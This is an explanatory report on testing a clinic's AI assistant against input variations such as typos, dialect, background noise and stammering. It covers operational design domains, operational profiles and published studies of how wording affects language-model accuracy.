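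Some conditions can be found only by observing a system where people use it. *Responsible AI in the wild* gives the example of a hospital floor where new imaging equipment hums at a particular frequency. A speech recognition provider could hardly have included that sound in its tests, yet it could raise the error rate, and more for some accents than for others. In Thailand, researchers visited clinics that used AI for eye screening and found that dim rooms spoiled the pictures. NIST's ARIA evaluation programme includes field testing, in which users answer a questionnaire after a session and annotators judge the logs separately, so it can reveal problems that only one of the two groups notices.

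Field observation covers few places and short periods, and people may behave differently when somebody is watching. For the clinics, most of the relevant behaviour also happens in patients' homes, so an observer in the waiting room would learn about the noise at reception but not about the bedroom lamp.

Operating data, meaning the messages, calls and photos that the service has received, cover far more people and can reveal patterns that nobody thought to ask about. Microsoft's guide gives an illustrative case of a login system with infrared cameras that fails five times more often at weekends, because people then log in from different places with more infrared light around them. The weekend pattern would show up in the log, but someone would still have to investigate to identify infrared light as the variation.

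Operating data leave out people who tried to use the service but couldn't. If the upload form rejects dark photos, the archive will contain few of them, even if many patients tried to submit them. The clinics' existing recordings are of calls with human receptionists, and patients may speak differently to a machine. If the team uses recordings, it should draw some of them at random, as AWS advises customers to do when they monitor recording quality. Calls that staff have flagged will overrepresent problems the staff already know about.

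### Deriving the conditions from recorded data

Researchers at the German Aerospace Center have developed a way to derive an operational design domain directly from recorded data. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, represent each recorded condition as a point with numerical coordinates. For a phone call, these could be the loudness of the speech and the loudness of the background. Each point gets a bell-shaped curve that scores how close any new condition is to it, from 0 to 1. The method then combines the scores α₁, α₂ and so on into a single value:

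α = 1 − (1 − α₁)(1 − α₂)…(1 − α_N)

If a new call scores 0.5 for closeness to one recorded call, 0.4 for another and almost 0 for the rest, the combined score is 1 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.7. The call belongs to the domain if this score reaches a threshold. To set the threshold, the researchers hold back some of the records and choose a value that wrongly excludes at most a set share of conditions like them. They can also mark conditions as outside the domain, and the method then narrows the nearby curves until those conditions score low enough.

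The researchers tested the method on an aircraft collision-avoidance system whose true domain they already knew. They built a domain for each of its components, using 622,110 recorded states for the vertical one and 385,925 for the horizontal one, and checked both domains against a million sampled conditions. Precision, the share of conditions placed inside the domain that belonged there, stayed above 0.99. Accepting every condition would have given a precision of 0.79 and 0.74. Recall, the share of conditions in the true domain that the method recognised, was much lower. With the threshold set to exclude at most 10% of valid conditions, it was 0.59 for the vertical component and 0.46 for the horizontal one.

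The low recall is the important result for anyone who builds a list from logs. The 10% limit held only for conditions similar to the recorded ones, and the aircraft records did not cover large parts of the true domain. A clinic that checks its list of variations against last year's calls could likewise find the list nearly complete, even though it omits much of what patients will send next year.

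The method finds gaps inside the data well. In another test, the researchers removed a region from the vertical component's domain and compared their method with a convex hull, the tightest boundary without dents that encloses all the points. The hull wrongly included 55% of the conditions in the removed region, while the new method included 4%. When the researchers also marked the region's recorded states as outside the domain, the new method's figure fell to about 0.5%. Separate ranges for each factor, such as those in Microsoft's goal RS1, enclose at least as much as a convex hull does. For example, if a clinic sets separate ranges that include soft voices and loud streets, it also accepts a soft voice on a loud street, which may be inaudible.

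Christensen and colleagues say that their domain shows where data are dense, not which conditions are safe. It includes dangerous conditions that appear in the records and excludes valid ones that don't. They present the method as support for expert judgement. For the clinics, the method would suit noise and brightness, which instruments can measure, better than dialect, which has no obvious numerical scale. It also merges near-identical records before it draws the boundary, so a condition that occurs daily counts no more than one that occurred once.

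### The dispute over failure mode and effects analysis

Failure mode and effects analysis starts from the system, whereas the sources described so far start from users and their surroundings. Engineers list the system's parts, how each part could fail, and the effect of each failure. Microsoft recommends this method in the 2022 Standard, which requires teams to define a system's predictable failures, including false positives and false negatives, and to work out how these would affect people in each intended use.

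Khlaaf argues that the technique does not suit AI. It comes from hardware safety, where parts such as relays fail at random and engineers can measure the average time between failures. Software failures are systematic, meaning that they come from the design and recur whenever the same conditions trigger them. Assigning software a random failure rate therefore does little to uncover the design fault. Khlaaf also objects that analyzing parts separately misses failures that emerge from the whole system. Versions of the technique for software exist, but she says they typically apply to low-level industrial controllers and programmable chips.

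Both objections apply to the clinic assistant. If it misreads a dialect word, it may do so nearly every time the word appears in a similar message. How often it fails then depends mostly on how often patients use the word, so a failure rate calculated for the model alone would be meaningless. The breathless caller illustrates the objection about separate parts. A worksheet that lists how each part could fail may have no row for this case, because neither the recogniser nor the language model has failed.

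Microsoft's recommendation is easier to defend for the narrower job of finding variations, because that job needs no failure rates and the Standard covers failures of the whole system. A team can follow a call from the handset to the final advice and ask at each stage which inputs would cause a wrong result. It might think of wind at the handset, a long silence at the recogniser, and a dialect word at the language model. This is quick, and it uses the provider's knowledge of the system, which patients and receptionists don't have.

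Khlaaf still sees a place for the technique in analysing hardware components, as part of a broader assessment of the whole system's behaviour. For interactions between components, she suggests other methods, including System-Theoretic Process Analysis. The clinics could reasonably use the worksheet as a source of candidate variations and leave any fields for failure rates blank. They would still need the hazard table, with at least one row for each pair of components that exchange information.

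### The clinic assistant's list

By this stage the team has many overlapping notes. The car industry often organises such material with classification trees, which divide each factor into separate classes. A tester can then build a case by picking one class from each factor. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) describes this as a systematic way to cover as much of the input space as possible, but considers trees too simple for a domain as complex as road traffic. They should be adequate for a first list at a clinic, as long as the team also notes which conditions tend to occur together, such as television noise and elderly callers in care homes.

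Suppose that the clinics settle on five variations. A real list would be longer and would probably include accents and mixed languages.

| Input variation | How the team found it | Classes | Correct behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typos | Random sample of typed messages | Slips in minor words; slips in the name of a symptom or body part | Same advice as for the clean message |
| Regional dialect in writing | Original messages behind the receptionists' notes | Single dialect words; dialect spelling and grammar throughout | Same advice as for standard English |
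| Loud background noise on calls | Reception staff and recordings | Traffic; television or other voices | Same advice, or a request to repeat if the words are inaudible |
| Dark or blurred photos | Interviews, and uploads that the form rejected | Affected skin still visible; not visible | Same advice if visible, otherwise a request for another photo |
| Stammered speech | Hazard table and a speech therapist | Repeated sounds; stretched sounds; silent blocks | Same advice, after the caller has had time to finish |

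Some of these entries may lie outside the assistant's operational design domain, but they stay on the list because patients will send them anyway.

The team should define the classes precisely enough that two people would sort the same message or call the same way. This will be hardest for stammered speech, because breathlessness also breaks up sentences and leaves long pauses. The assistant has to disregard pauses caused by a stammer but treat those caused by breathlessness as a symptom, so the test recordings need to include callers who stammer, callers who are short of breath, and callers who do both.

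## Estimating how often each variation occurs

If the clinics ran the same number of tests for each of the five input variations on their list, they would be treating stammered speech as if it were as common as typos. An operational profile gives the frequency of each variation. John Musa, an engineer at AT&T Bell Labs, and two co-authors set out the idea in 1987. Musa (1996) writes in *The Operational Profile* that the aim was to make software tests as realistic as possible, so that measured reliability would reflect real use.

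### Musa's operational profile

Musa (1993), in *Operational profiles in software-reliability engineering*, calls the profile a "quantitative characterization of how a system will be used". In practice it is a complete list of what the system does, with a probability for each entry. Musa (1999), in *How Testers Can Use a Software Reliability Engineering Maturity Model*, gives the profile of a call-forwarding service adapted from an AT&T project. With similar entries merged, it looks like this:

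| Operation | Probability |
|---|---|
| Forward a voice call (five kinds) | 0.74 |
| Forward a fax | 0.15 |
| Take down a subscriber's forwarding numbers | 0.10 |
| Check part of the number database | 0.009 |
| Add or delete a subscriber | 0.001 |
| Recover from a hardware failure | 0.000001 |

The project gave fax calls 15% of its test cases. A team with 500 tests that followed the table strictly would give half a test to adding and deleting subscribers and none to recovering from a hardware failure, which could cut everybody off. Musa therefore allocates tests by how critical an operation is as well as how often it occurs.

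In *More Reliable Software Faster and Cheaper*, a StickyMinds article for testers, Musa writes that the business side of a company usually has more data on use than the engineers realise, though software teams often worry that they can't find the probabilities. Figures may come from an earlier release, a similar product or the business case for a new one. Failing that, the team can make a reasonable estimate, and Musa considers a profile with errors in it far better than no profile. The clinics' phone system and upload form already count calls and photos, but figures for dialect are harder to find because nobody routinely records whether a patient wrote "airm" or "arm".

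### The request and the form it takes

Patients can make the same request in many forms, and a list of requests doesn't show how common each form is. Musa's method assigns test cases to an operation according to the profile and then picks among the possible inputs for that operation with equal probability. Zhao replaces the equal probabilities with a second set of frequencies, which also have to come from real use. The resulting profile for a population of users *u* has two levels:

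P_u(d) = the probability that a request from this population is request d

K_u(x | d) = the probability that somebody who makes request d does so in the form x

The vertical bar means "given". Multiplying the two gives the probability that the next contact is request d in form x. If F(x) is the probability that the system fails on input x, the overall failure probability is

Σ_d P_u(d) × Σ_x K_u(x | d) × F(x).

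The inner sum is the failure rate for one request, averaged over the ways people make it. The outer sum averages those rates over all requests.

Suppose that 0.5% of the clinics' contacts are about new chest pain. Of these, 45% arrive as clean typed messages, 30% as messages with typos, 5% in written dialect, 17% as quiet calls and 3% as noisy calls. The probability that a contact is a noisy call about new chest pain is 0.005 × 0.03 = 0.00015, or 15 of the 100,000 contacts a month. If the team divided its chest-pain tests equally among the five forms, noisy calls would make up 20% of them instead of 3%, so a plain average of the results would give noisy calls too much weight.

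How often each input variation occurs depends on the user's situation. People with a rash will send more photos than people with a headache, and someone who is frightened may phone instead of typing. If noisy calls are 4% of all contacts but 8% of urgent ones, using only the overall figure understates the danger.

Zhao suggests three sources for the second level: corrections that users made to their own messages, different expressions of the same request in past records, and controlled elicitation. For the last, the clinics could describe a symptom to volunteers, preferably with a picture so that they don't copy the wording, and ask them to contact the assistant about it. Each form must preserve the request, and software that measures how similar two sentences are can't establish that on its own.

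Zhao also warns against counting a variation twice. If the clinics measure failures on a random sample of real calls, the result already includes the effect of noisy calls. Adding an allowance for noise would make the assistant look worse than it is.

### Why the mix matters

In *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, Hans-Werner Wiesbrock, who works for a German engineering company, imagines an AI system that tells dogs from cats in photos. It recognises 95% of the cats and 85% of the dogs. Two testers each try it on 1,000 pictures:

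| Pictures | Dogs | Cats | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| First tester | 100 | 900 | 94% |
| Second tester | 900 | 100 | 86% |
| In the proportions found in Germany | 429 | 571 | 90.7% |

The maker has promised 90% accuracy in Germany, and the system meets that target. The first tester would overstate its accuracy, and the second would wrongly reject it. Both marked the pictures correctly, and both could have reached 90.7% by weighting their results to match the real ratio of dogs to cats, about 3 to 4.

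With two classes of input, the error in the result equals the error in one class's share multiplied by the difference between the two success rates. The second tester's share of dogs was too high by 47 percentage points and the success rates differ by 10 points, so the result was too low by 0.47 × 10 = 4.7 points. If a system handles both classes equally well, the mix doesn't affect the result. The clinics should therefore take most care over the shares of variations that seem to change the assistant's advice, and rough figures will do for the others.

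Results for real language models show the same pattern. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models*, built a statistical model called HIP-LLM. It estimates a success rate for each kind of task and combines the rates using weights from an operational profile. (Zhao is one of the authors.) They gave several models, now superseded, two reading tests: BoolQ, which has yes-or-no questions on short passages, and RACE-H, which has multiple-choice questions at high-school level. GPT-4o scored 90.9% on BoolQ and 55.2% on RACE-H, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 90.0% and 84.0%. The researchers then varied the assumed share of RACE-H questions. HIP-LLM produces ranges, but plain weighted averages of the scores are enough to show the effect:

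| Assumed share of RACE-H questions | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 87.3% | 89.4% |
| 51.7% | 72.4% | 86.9% |
| 90% | 58.8% | 84.6% |

The two models would score about the same for a buyer whose users mostly ask yes-or-no questions, but 26 points apart for a buyer with the opposite mix. The paper's table of scores ranks GPT-4o last of four models on RACE-H, but its discussion of the estimates ranks it second, so the size of GPT-4o's drop is uncertain. The profiles were also simulated, because the researchers had no records of real use.

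In *Application of Software Reliability Modeling to Product Quality and Test Process* (1990), an industry team predicted a large system's reliability from its tests, but measured a different reliability when outside users tried the system. The team attributed the difference to differences in the operational profile.

### From single frequencies to combinations

A profile for the clinics has to cover combinations, such as a noisy call from somebody who stammers. Writing down a probability for each combination would take 4,096 numbers for the six factors of four levels each from the start of this report, and someone would have to revise many of them whenever the team split a class in two. Wiesbrock's method needs only the frequencies of the 24 separate levels and a description of how the factors depend on each other. It has four steps, which Wiesbrock illustrates with the weather on a railway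 line.

1. *Divide each condition into classes.* Rainfall might be snow, heavy rain, light rain or none. Ideally the team goes on dividing until the system is about equally likely to fail anywhere within a class. Wiesbrock admits that nobody can do this systematically with realistic resources and advises making the classes as fine as is practical.
2. *Give each factor its overall frequencies, ignoring the other factors.* For example, the team looks up how often it snows in Germany over a whole year. Each season gets a quarter.
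3. *State the dependencies.* Some are strict, such as no snow in warm weather. Others are tendencies, such as higher temperatures around midday. Two factors may also depend on a third, as snow and a low sun both depend on the season, so the team adds the season to the model.
4. *Compute the joint distribution, which is the probability of every combination.* An algorithm looks for probabilities that reproduce the frequencies from step 2 and follow the dependencies from step 3 as closely as those frequencies allow. A further setting controls how strictly a tendency holds, so that fog can still occur now and then at midday.

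Wiesbrock reports that in experiments even rough statistical models gave significantly better results than combinatorial testing, which ignores frequency. But the method can only use the dependencies that somebody has thought of.

The clinics' noisy calls show what a missed dependency can do. Suppose that 25% of contacts are phone calls and the other 75% are written, with or without a photo. A survey finds that 10% of all patients were somewhere loud when they got in touch. If the two facts had nothing to do with each other, noisy calls would be 0.25 × 0.10 = 2.5% of contacts. But people who are out in the street may find it easier to phone than to type. When staff listen to a sample of calls, they hear loud noise on 16% of them, so the true share is 0.25 × 0.16 = 4%. Subtraction fills in the rest of the table:

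| | Loud surroundings | Quiet surroundings | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone call | 4% | 21% | 25% |
| Written contact | 6% | 69% | 75% |
| Total | 10% | 90% | 100% |

Assuming independence would have undercounted noisy calls by 1,500 a month. Correcting the error required someone to listen to the calls, because the totals alone are compatible with any share of noisy calls from 0% (if nobody in a loud place phones) to 10% (if everybody there does). The 6% in the lower row can be left out of the tests, because street noise doesn't affect a typed message.

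### What published chat logs can supply

A clinic without its own records might try to estimate frequencies from published collections of chatbot conversations. One of the largest, WildChat, contains a million conversations with ChatGPT. According to *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026), the conversations date from April 2023 to May 2024 and include ambiguous requests and messages that mix languages. *An Empirical Study of Interaction Smells in Multi-Turn Human-LLM Collaborative Code Generation* (2026) reports that English accounts for over 50% of interactions in WildChat and over 60% in LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of similar size that covers more than 150 languages.

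These shares describe the people who used two free research services. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025) points out that people had to agree to share their transcripts and IP addresses to use WildChat's chatbot. Someone with an embarrassing rash might well have refused. The paper also cites an analysis of 1,000 random WildChat prompts in which about 62% fell into a category called "assisting/creative writing". The clinics can use the collections to find forms of input they hadn't thought of, but they shouldn't copy the percentages.

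Published figures on style are scarcer, and it is hard to find one for how many chatbot messages contain typos or dialect. In *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (2025), human users wrote conversationally about as often as formally, though the balance varied by task. Users simulated by language models were mostly formal and always polite. A clinic that used a language model to generate its "typical" messages would therefore probably get too few informal ones.

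Old transcripts of chats with human staff have a similar bias. *Mind the Gap* (Zhang and Yu, 2025) compared messages that customers sent to human agents with messages that customers sent to chatbots. A language model scored each message from 1 to 5 on six qualities. Messages to humans scored 5.3% higher for grammar and 14.5% higher for politeness, but did not differ significantly in clarity, useful detail or emotion. The two groups of customers may have differed in other ways, but the result is a good reason not to estimate how often typos occur from messages to the clinics' receptionists. For privacy reasons, Zhang and Yu, who work at Amazon, published only the relative differences, so a clinic can't use the study to estimate how many messages have bad grammar.

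The clinics will have to count for themselves. For typos they could use a rule-based grammar checker, which the researchers behind *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026) ran on real users' messages to count possible errors. A checker will also flag drug names and Scots spellings, and it will miss a typo that happens to be a word, such as "chest pan". Staff can correct for both by reading a sample. Suppose the checker flags 40% of written messages, and staff find a real typo in 85% of the flagged messages and 10% of the others. The share with typos is then

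0.40 × 0.85 + 0.60 × 0.10 = 0.34 + 0.06 = 40% of written messages,

which is 30% of all contacts. The agreement with the checker's own 40% is a coincidence, because here the false alarms and the misses cancel out.

### People missing from the logs

Usage logs are least reliable where the system works worst, because people stop using a service that fails them. Suppose a month's trial log contains 100,000 completed contacts, of which 3,000 are noisy calls. If a quarter of noisy callers hang up before the end, 4,000 must have tried. If 3% of everyone else gives up too, the other 97,000 completed contacts came from 100,000 attempts. The share of noisy calls among all attempts is

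4,000 ÷ 104,000 = 3.8%,

compared with 3% in the log. If the assistant got worse at handling noise, more of these callers would hang up and the log would show even fewer of them. A team that relied on the log might then give noise less testing.

To avoid this, the clinics can treat giving up as one of the ways a contact can end. Zhao does so in the billing example, where a conversation ends with an answer, a referral to a person, abandonment or a length limit. The phone system can record when a caller hung up, and the upload form can count rejected photos. Neither will count patients who never tried the assistant because they heard it was bad. The clinics could look for them among people who come to the front desk instead, or ask about the assistant in a survey of all registered patients.

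Users who continue after a bad answer may change how they write. *Beyond Bilingual* (2026) examines when people who speak four languages switch between them while talking to a chatbot, and lists a misunderstanding by the chatbot as one trigger. A Polish patient might start in Polish, get a useless answer and continue in poor English. A count of all messages would then show mostly English, so the team should look at the first message of each conversation separately.

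### Small groups and privacy

Some groups send too few messages for a stable estimate. If a village clinic has received 50 written messages and none was in dialect, its own data give a share of 0%, which is hard to believe when the figure for the whole clinic group is 8%. Zhao recommends partial pooling, which pulls the estimate for a small group towards the average of similar groups. HIP-LLM does this for success rates, and the same arithmetic works for shares. Let the average be μ and let ν be the number of messages that the average counts for. If a clinic has C dialect messages among N, the pooled estimate is

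(C + μν) ÷ (N + ν).

With μ = 0.08 and ν = 100, the village clinic gets (0 + 8) ÷ (50 + 100) = 5.3%. The estimate for a clinic with 5,000 messages would stay close to its own observed rate. Choosing ν requires judgement, though it can be based partly on how much the larger clinics differ from each other. If ν is too high, the estimates hide real local differences, and a clinic in a strongly Scots-speaking town would look like all the others.

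Privacy limits the data further, because medical messages are sensitive and patients may not have agreed to their use in testing. The clinics can reduce the problem by having their own staff sort the sample and pass on only the counts. But even a count can identify someone. If a small practice reports one caller a month who stammers, the receptionist will know who it is, so it is safer for several clinics to combine their counts.

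### Intervals in place of single figures

All of these estimates are uncertain. Zhao suggests using an interval, or a set of plausible profiles, where the data don't justify one number. If staff find two stammered calls in a random sample of 1,000 contacts, the best estimate is 0.2%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.02% to 0.7%, or from 24 to about 720 contacts a month.

The team can then check whether the uncertainty affects its decision. In an earlier example, the clinics accepted serious failures in at most 0.5% of contacts from people who need an appointment, and the assistant failed 4% of the noisy calls among them and 0.3% of the rest. If noisy calls make up a share s of these contacts, the overall failure rate in per cent is

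4s + 0.3(1 − s) = 0.3 + 3.7s.

The rate is 0.41% if the share s is 3%, which passes, and 0.52% if it is 6%, which fails. The assistant stops passing when s reaches about 5.4%. If the interval for s runs from 3% to 6%, the clinics can't say that the assistant meets the threshold, however precisely they have measured the two failure rates. They need to listen to more calls or reduce the failures on noisy ones. If the interval runs from 3% to 5%, the assistant passes at every value in it, so they can stop counting calls.

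With several variations, the team can calculate the result for each plausible profile and report the lowest and highest. It can't take the worst end of every interval, because the shares of all the combinations have to add up to 100%. HIP-LLM also allows the weights to be probability distributions, which makes some profiles more plausible than others.

A confidence interval accounts only for random sampling error. If the sample comes from a log that leaves out people who hung up, a larger sample will give a narrower interval around the wrong figure. The team has to use judgement to widen the interval and should record its reasons.

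### The clinic assistant's frequencies

Suppose the clinics arrive at these figures, all of them invented:

| Input variation | Share of all contacts | Contacts a month | Share within its channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typos | 30% | 30,000 | 40% of written contacts |
| Regional dialect in writing | 6% | 6,000 | 8% of written contacts |
| Loud background noise on calls | 4% | 4,000 | 16% of calls |
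| Dark or blurred photos | 2% | 2,000 | 20% of photos, if 10,000 contacts include one |
| Stammered speech | 0.2% | 200 | 0.8% of calls |

The shares add up to 42.2%, but fewer contacts may be affected because one contact can have several variations, such as a blurred photo sent with a misspelled message in dialect. Written contacts with at least one variation make up 30% of all contacts if dialect and poor photos occur only alongside typos, and 38% if the three never overlap. Calls add between 4% and 4.2%, so between 34% and 42.2% of all contacts have at least one variation.

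To measure how often variations occur together, staff should mark every variation they notice in a sampled contact, not just the main one. They also need a rule for Scots spellings, which they could otherwise count as typos, dialect or both. Even this won't produce a usable count of the rarest combinations. If people who stammer are as likely as other callers to phone from somewhere loud, about 32 contacts a month will include both a stammer and background noise, and a random sample of 1,000 contacts will probably contain none of them.

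## How writing style and dialect affect language models

The clinics estimate that 30,000 contacts a month contain typos and 6,000 are in written dialect. How much to test each variation also depends on how often it changes the assistant's advice. Published experiments offer some early evidence on this, but none involved this assistant or its patients.

### A study of email assistants

Chen, Dutt and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Request*, gave email assistants the same requests in different wording. The information requested, the evidence available and the correct result all stayed the same. The researchers varied five aspects of style:

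| Aspect | One version | The other version |
|---|---|---|
| Directness | A question or command | A hint, a stated need or an observation |
| Formality | Complete sentences without slang | Contractions, shorthand and loose punctuation |
| Verbosity | Brief, with the request near the start | The same request among chatter and hedging |
| Emotion | Calm | Frustrated, anxious or urgent |
| Grammar | Standard written English | Unusual word order with systematic slips |

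Except for formality, the version in the middle column is a plain rewrite, used as a control in case rewriting itself does harm. A language model wrote all of these versions. For dialect, a rule-based program converted the requests into Indian, Colloquial Singapore, Black South African and Nigerian English. It masked usernames, addresses and times first to keep them unchanged.

Every variant had to keep the original's numbers and protected details and pass a second language model's check that it requested exactly the same information. It also had to show the intended style or, for dialect, at least two documented features of the variety. Variants in most of the marked styles also had to read like something a person would type. Two of the researchers labelled 120 variants by hand. Agreement was complete on whether the meaning was preserved, and 80% or slightly more on style and naturalness.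 The meaning check is the most important one for the clinics to copy, because without it a worse answer might only reflect a different question.

The study used three benchmarks. The researchers sampled 400 questions from EnronQA, a collection of questions about people's email archives. For each question, a search program picks out five emails before the model answers. The researchers also used the 50 conversations in ToolTalk's hard set, in which an agent (an assistant that can operate other software) has to carry out requests, and the 90 email tasks in WorkBench. A WorkBench task counts as correct only if the agent leaves the simulated office system in exactly the right state.

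Each variant has a matching original, so the researchers could compare results request by request. For EnronQA they used McNemar's test, which considers only the questions where the two results differ. Indirect wording reduced the number of correct answers from 371 to 358. The reported p-value, the probability of a result this lopsided if wording made no difference, is 0.007. That is consistent with the rewrite making 17 correct answers wrong and 4 wrong answers correct. If the researchers had compared the two percentages as though the questions were unrelated, the p-value would have been about 0.1, and they might have dismissed the effect as chance. For the two agent benchmarks, they ran every task three times, averaged the results, and resampled the tasks 10,000 times to see how much the average difference varied.

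### Indirect, formal and casual requests

The main results are for one model, GPT-5.6 Terra. The table shows changes in percentage points, and an asterisk marks a p-value below 0.05. Each benchmark has its own measure of success, so the columns aren't directly comparable.

| Wording | EnronQA | ToolTalk | WorkBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original score | 92.8% | 52.7% | 90.7% |
| Indirect | −3.2* | −22.4* | −10.7* |
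| Formal | −1.0 | −13.9* | −12.2* |
| Casual | −1.0 | −4.0 | −0.4 |
| Verbose | −3.0* | −4.7 | −1.9 |
| Emotional | +0.5 | −8.7 | −8.5* |
| Ungrammatical | −1.8 | −9.3* | −4.1 |
| Indian English | −3.9* | −14.7* | −1.9 |
| Singapore English | −2.6* | −8.7* | −7.0* |
| Black South African English | −2.7* | 0.0 | −0.7 |
| Nigerian English | −2.7* | −6.8 | −0.4 |

Including the four controls, the study made 42 such comparisons and did not correct for their number. If wording had no effect, about two would have p-values below 0.05 by chance, but 16 did. The pattern is therefore real, though some of the individual results marked with asterisks may be due to chance. The p-values for ungrammatical requests on ToolTalk and Singapore English on WorkBench are just below 0.05. One control, the concise rewrite, also lowered the ToolTalk score by 9 points, so rewriting can reduce performance even when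 it isn't meant to.

Formal requests significantly hurt performance on both agent benchmarks, while casual ones had no significant effect on any of the three benchmarks. A team relying on intuition would probably test slang and careless punctuation and overlook polite, complete sentences. Casual wording isn't always safe, however. When the researchers replaced the search program for EnronQA, casual questions significantly lowered the same model's score, by 3.2 points.

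The clinics' list of five variations omits indirect and formal messages, probably because nobody thinks of them as faulty. Many patients write indirectly to a doctor: "I don't like to bother anyone, but my chest has been a bit tight since Tuesday." The team should include some messages like this in its early comparison before deciding they are harmless.

### What went wrong in each case

On EnronQA, the researchers could check whether the search had passed the right email to the model. Verbose questions lowered accuracy mostly by making the search miss that email. With BM25, a search method that matches words, accuracy fell by 26 points because the extra words pushed the right email out of the top five results. Among questions for which the search had originally found the right email, it still found it 95.7% of the time in the least padded quarter, but only 44.6% of the time in the most padded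 quarter. With SPLADE, which uses a trained model to weight the terms and was used for the main results, accuracy fell by only 3 points. If the clinic assistant looks up medical guidance before it answers, a patient who adds a page of family history could cause the same failure, and a better search program might be enough to fix it.

A better search program would help less with indirect and dialect requests. Indirect wording reduced accuracy by 3.2 points but reduced the share of questions for which the search found the right email by only 1.8 points. For the four dialects together, the figures were 3.0 and 0.9. Much of the drop in accuracy therefore arose when the model read and answered the question. The researchers examined 44 cases in which the model had the right email and answered the original question correctly but the reworded one incorrectly. The most common fault, found in 19 cases,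 was content that the email didn't support.

The marked styles also had a larger effect on complicated questions. They caused the model to give wrong answers to 1.6% of the simple questions it had previously answered correctly, but to 4.1% of those that asked two or more things at once. Patients often combine questions, for example by asking about a rash and a repeat prescription in one message.

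The agents mostly failed by omitting required actions. On ToolTalk, the share of required actions the agent carried out fell by 11.3 points for indirect requests and 10.3 for formal ones, while the rate of wrong actions did not change significantly. On WorkBench, formal wording raised the share of tasks in which the agent took no action from 0.4% to 12.2%, which accounts for nearly all of the drop in performance. Indirect wording rarely stopped the agent from acting, but the agent's actions matched the required ones less well. If the clinics let their assistant book appointments, they should therefore check the appointment book as well as the reply, because the assistant could send a patient a friendly, fluent reply without booking the appointment.

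Chen and colleagues suggest that models do worse when the wording hides the requested action. The action is the main verb in "Delete Sam's email", but it moves to a subordinate clause in "I would be grateful if you could delete Sam's email", and an indirect request may not state it at all. Their analysis of sentence structure supports this explanation for indirect and formal requests, but it can't be the whole explanation. On WorkBench, verbose requests kept the original main verb in place even less often than formal ones did, yet they lowered scores by only 1.9 points, which was not significant.

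### Medical questions

*The MedPerturb Dataset* (Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues, 2025) compared four models, including GPT-4, with 36 medical students. The study expanded 200 medical cases into 800 texts by changing or removing the patient's gender, adding hesitant or colourful language, or turning the case into a conversation or a summary. The models and students answered three yes-or-no questions about whether the patient could manage at home, should come in, and needed a test or other resource. Three students read each text, and each model answered three times.

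The models were more cautious than the students and hardly ever recommended managing at home. The researchers also concluded that changes of gender and style affected the models more. They based this on mutual information, which measures how well the answer to the original case predicts the answer to the changed one. This measure is seriously flawed here because a model that answers "no" to every case never changes its answer, yet its mutual information is zero, since a constant answer carries no information. Models that nearly always give the same answer will therefore get low values however stable they are. Added hesitation can also change the facts of a case, since "I think I maybe have chest pain" is less definite than "I have chest pain". The result is a good reason to test style, but it doesn't give the clinics a failure rate to use in their ranking.

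The summaries affected the students more than they affected the models. When students read a summary written by GPT-4 instead of the original case, they recommended managing the condition at home over 30% more often and recommended tests or other resources about 20% less often. If the assistant passes difficult cases to a nurse, the clinics should let the nurse see the patient's own message.

*The Medium is the Message* (Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues, 2025) studied realistic changes to the non-clinical content of patient messages. MIT News reports that typos, extra white space and colourful language could all make a model's treatment recommendations less accurate. Recommendations shifted by 7–9% on average, as summarised in *This Treatment Works, Right?* (Yun, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026). According to MIT IMES's *LLMs factor in unrelated information when recommending medical treatments*,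 the changes were more likely to alter the advice given to women, and a higher percentage of women were wrongly advised not to seek care. This is the dangerous kind of error for the clinics, so they should report the effect of typos for women and men separately.

Yun and colleagues studied how patients frame questions. They built 6,614 pairs of questions, such as "Does this treatment work?" and "Does this treatment not work?", and gave eight models the same clinical trial summaries for both questions in a pair. They then used another model to judge whether the two answers reached the same conclusion about the evidence.

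They also asked the positive question twice, without changing a word. The two answers agreed only 76.2% of the time, compared with 72.0% when the framing differed. The answers therefore disagreed 28.0% of the time with different framing, but they would have disagreed 23.8% of the time anyway. A clinic that tested each message once in each form and blamed every difference on the wording would greatly exaggerate the effect, so it also needs to send the unchanged message twice.

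The gap between same and different framing was 3.0 points for single questions and 7.7 points for four-turn conversations. Wording may not explain all of this increase, because the simulated patient also mentioned friends' experiences and drew conclusions of their own. Using plain language instead of technical terms made no significant difference, although the researchers had expected it to. However, experts had selected the documents that all the models received. In a system that searches for its own documents, plain wording could still lead to different ones.

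### Typing errors

Ganesh, Dozier and Seals (2026), in *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification*, tested 41 small open models, with up to 9 billion parameters. The models had to identify the purpose of a short command, such as setting an alarm. For the test of robustness, the researchers took 500 voice-assistant commands and changed them in four ways. These are the losses for the 28 models that did reasonably well on clean text:

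| Change | Loss of accuracy |
|---|---|
| Typos | 1.3 to 25.9 points among the models reported individually |
| Swapped neighbouring words | 2.2 points on average, 6.4 at most |
| No punctuation | None on average |
| All lower case | Exactly 0.0 points for every model |

The last row is suspicious because even a harmless change usually flips an answer or two across 28 models. The simplest explanation is that the commands were already in lower case, so the test changed nothing. The clinics shouldn't conclude from this result that capital letters never matter.

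Accuracy on clean text did not predict how well a model handled typos. Qwen2-7B-Instruct had the highest accuracy on clean text, 71.8%, but fell 11.7 points to 60.1% with typos. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct fell only 1.3 points, from 62.4% to 61.1%. A buyer who looked only at clean text would not have known that typos eliminated the first model's lead of more than nine points. The test used only one set of random typos, and another set might give somewhat different losses.

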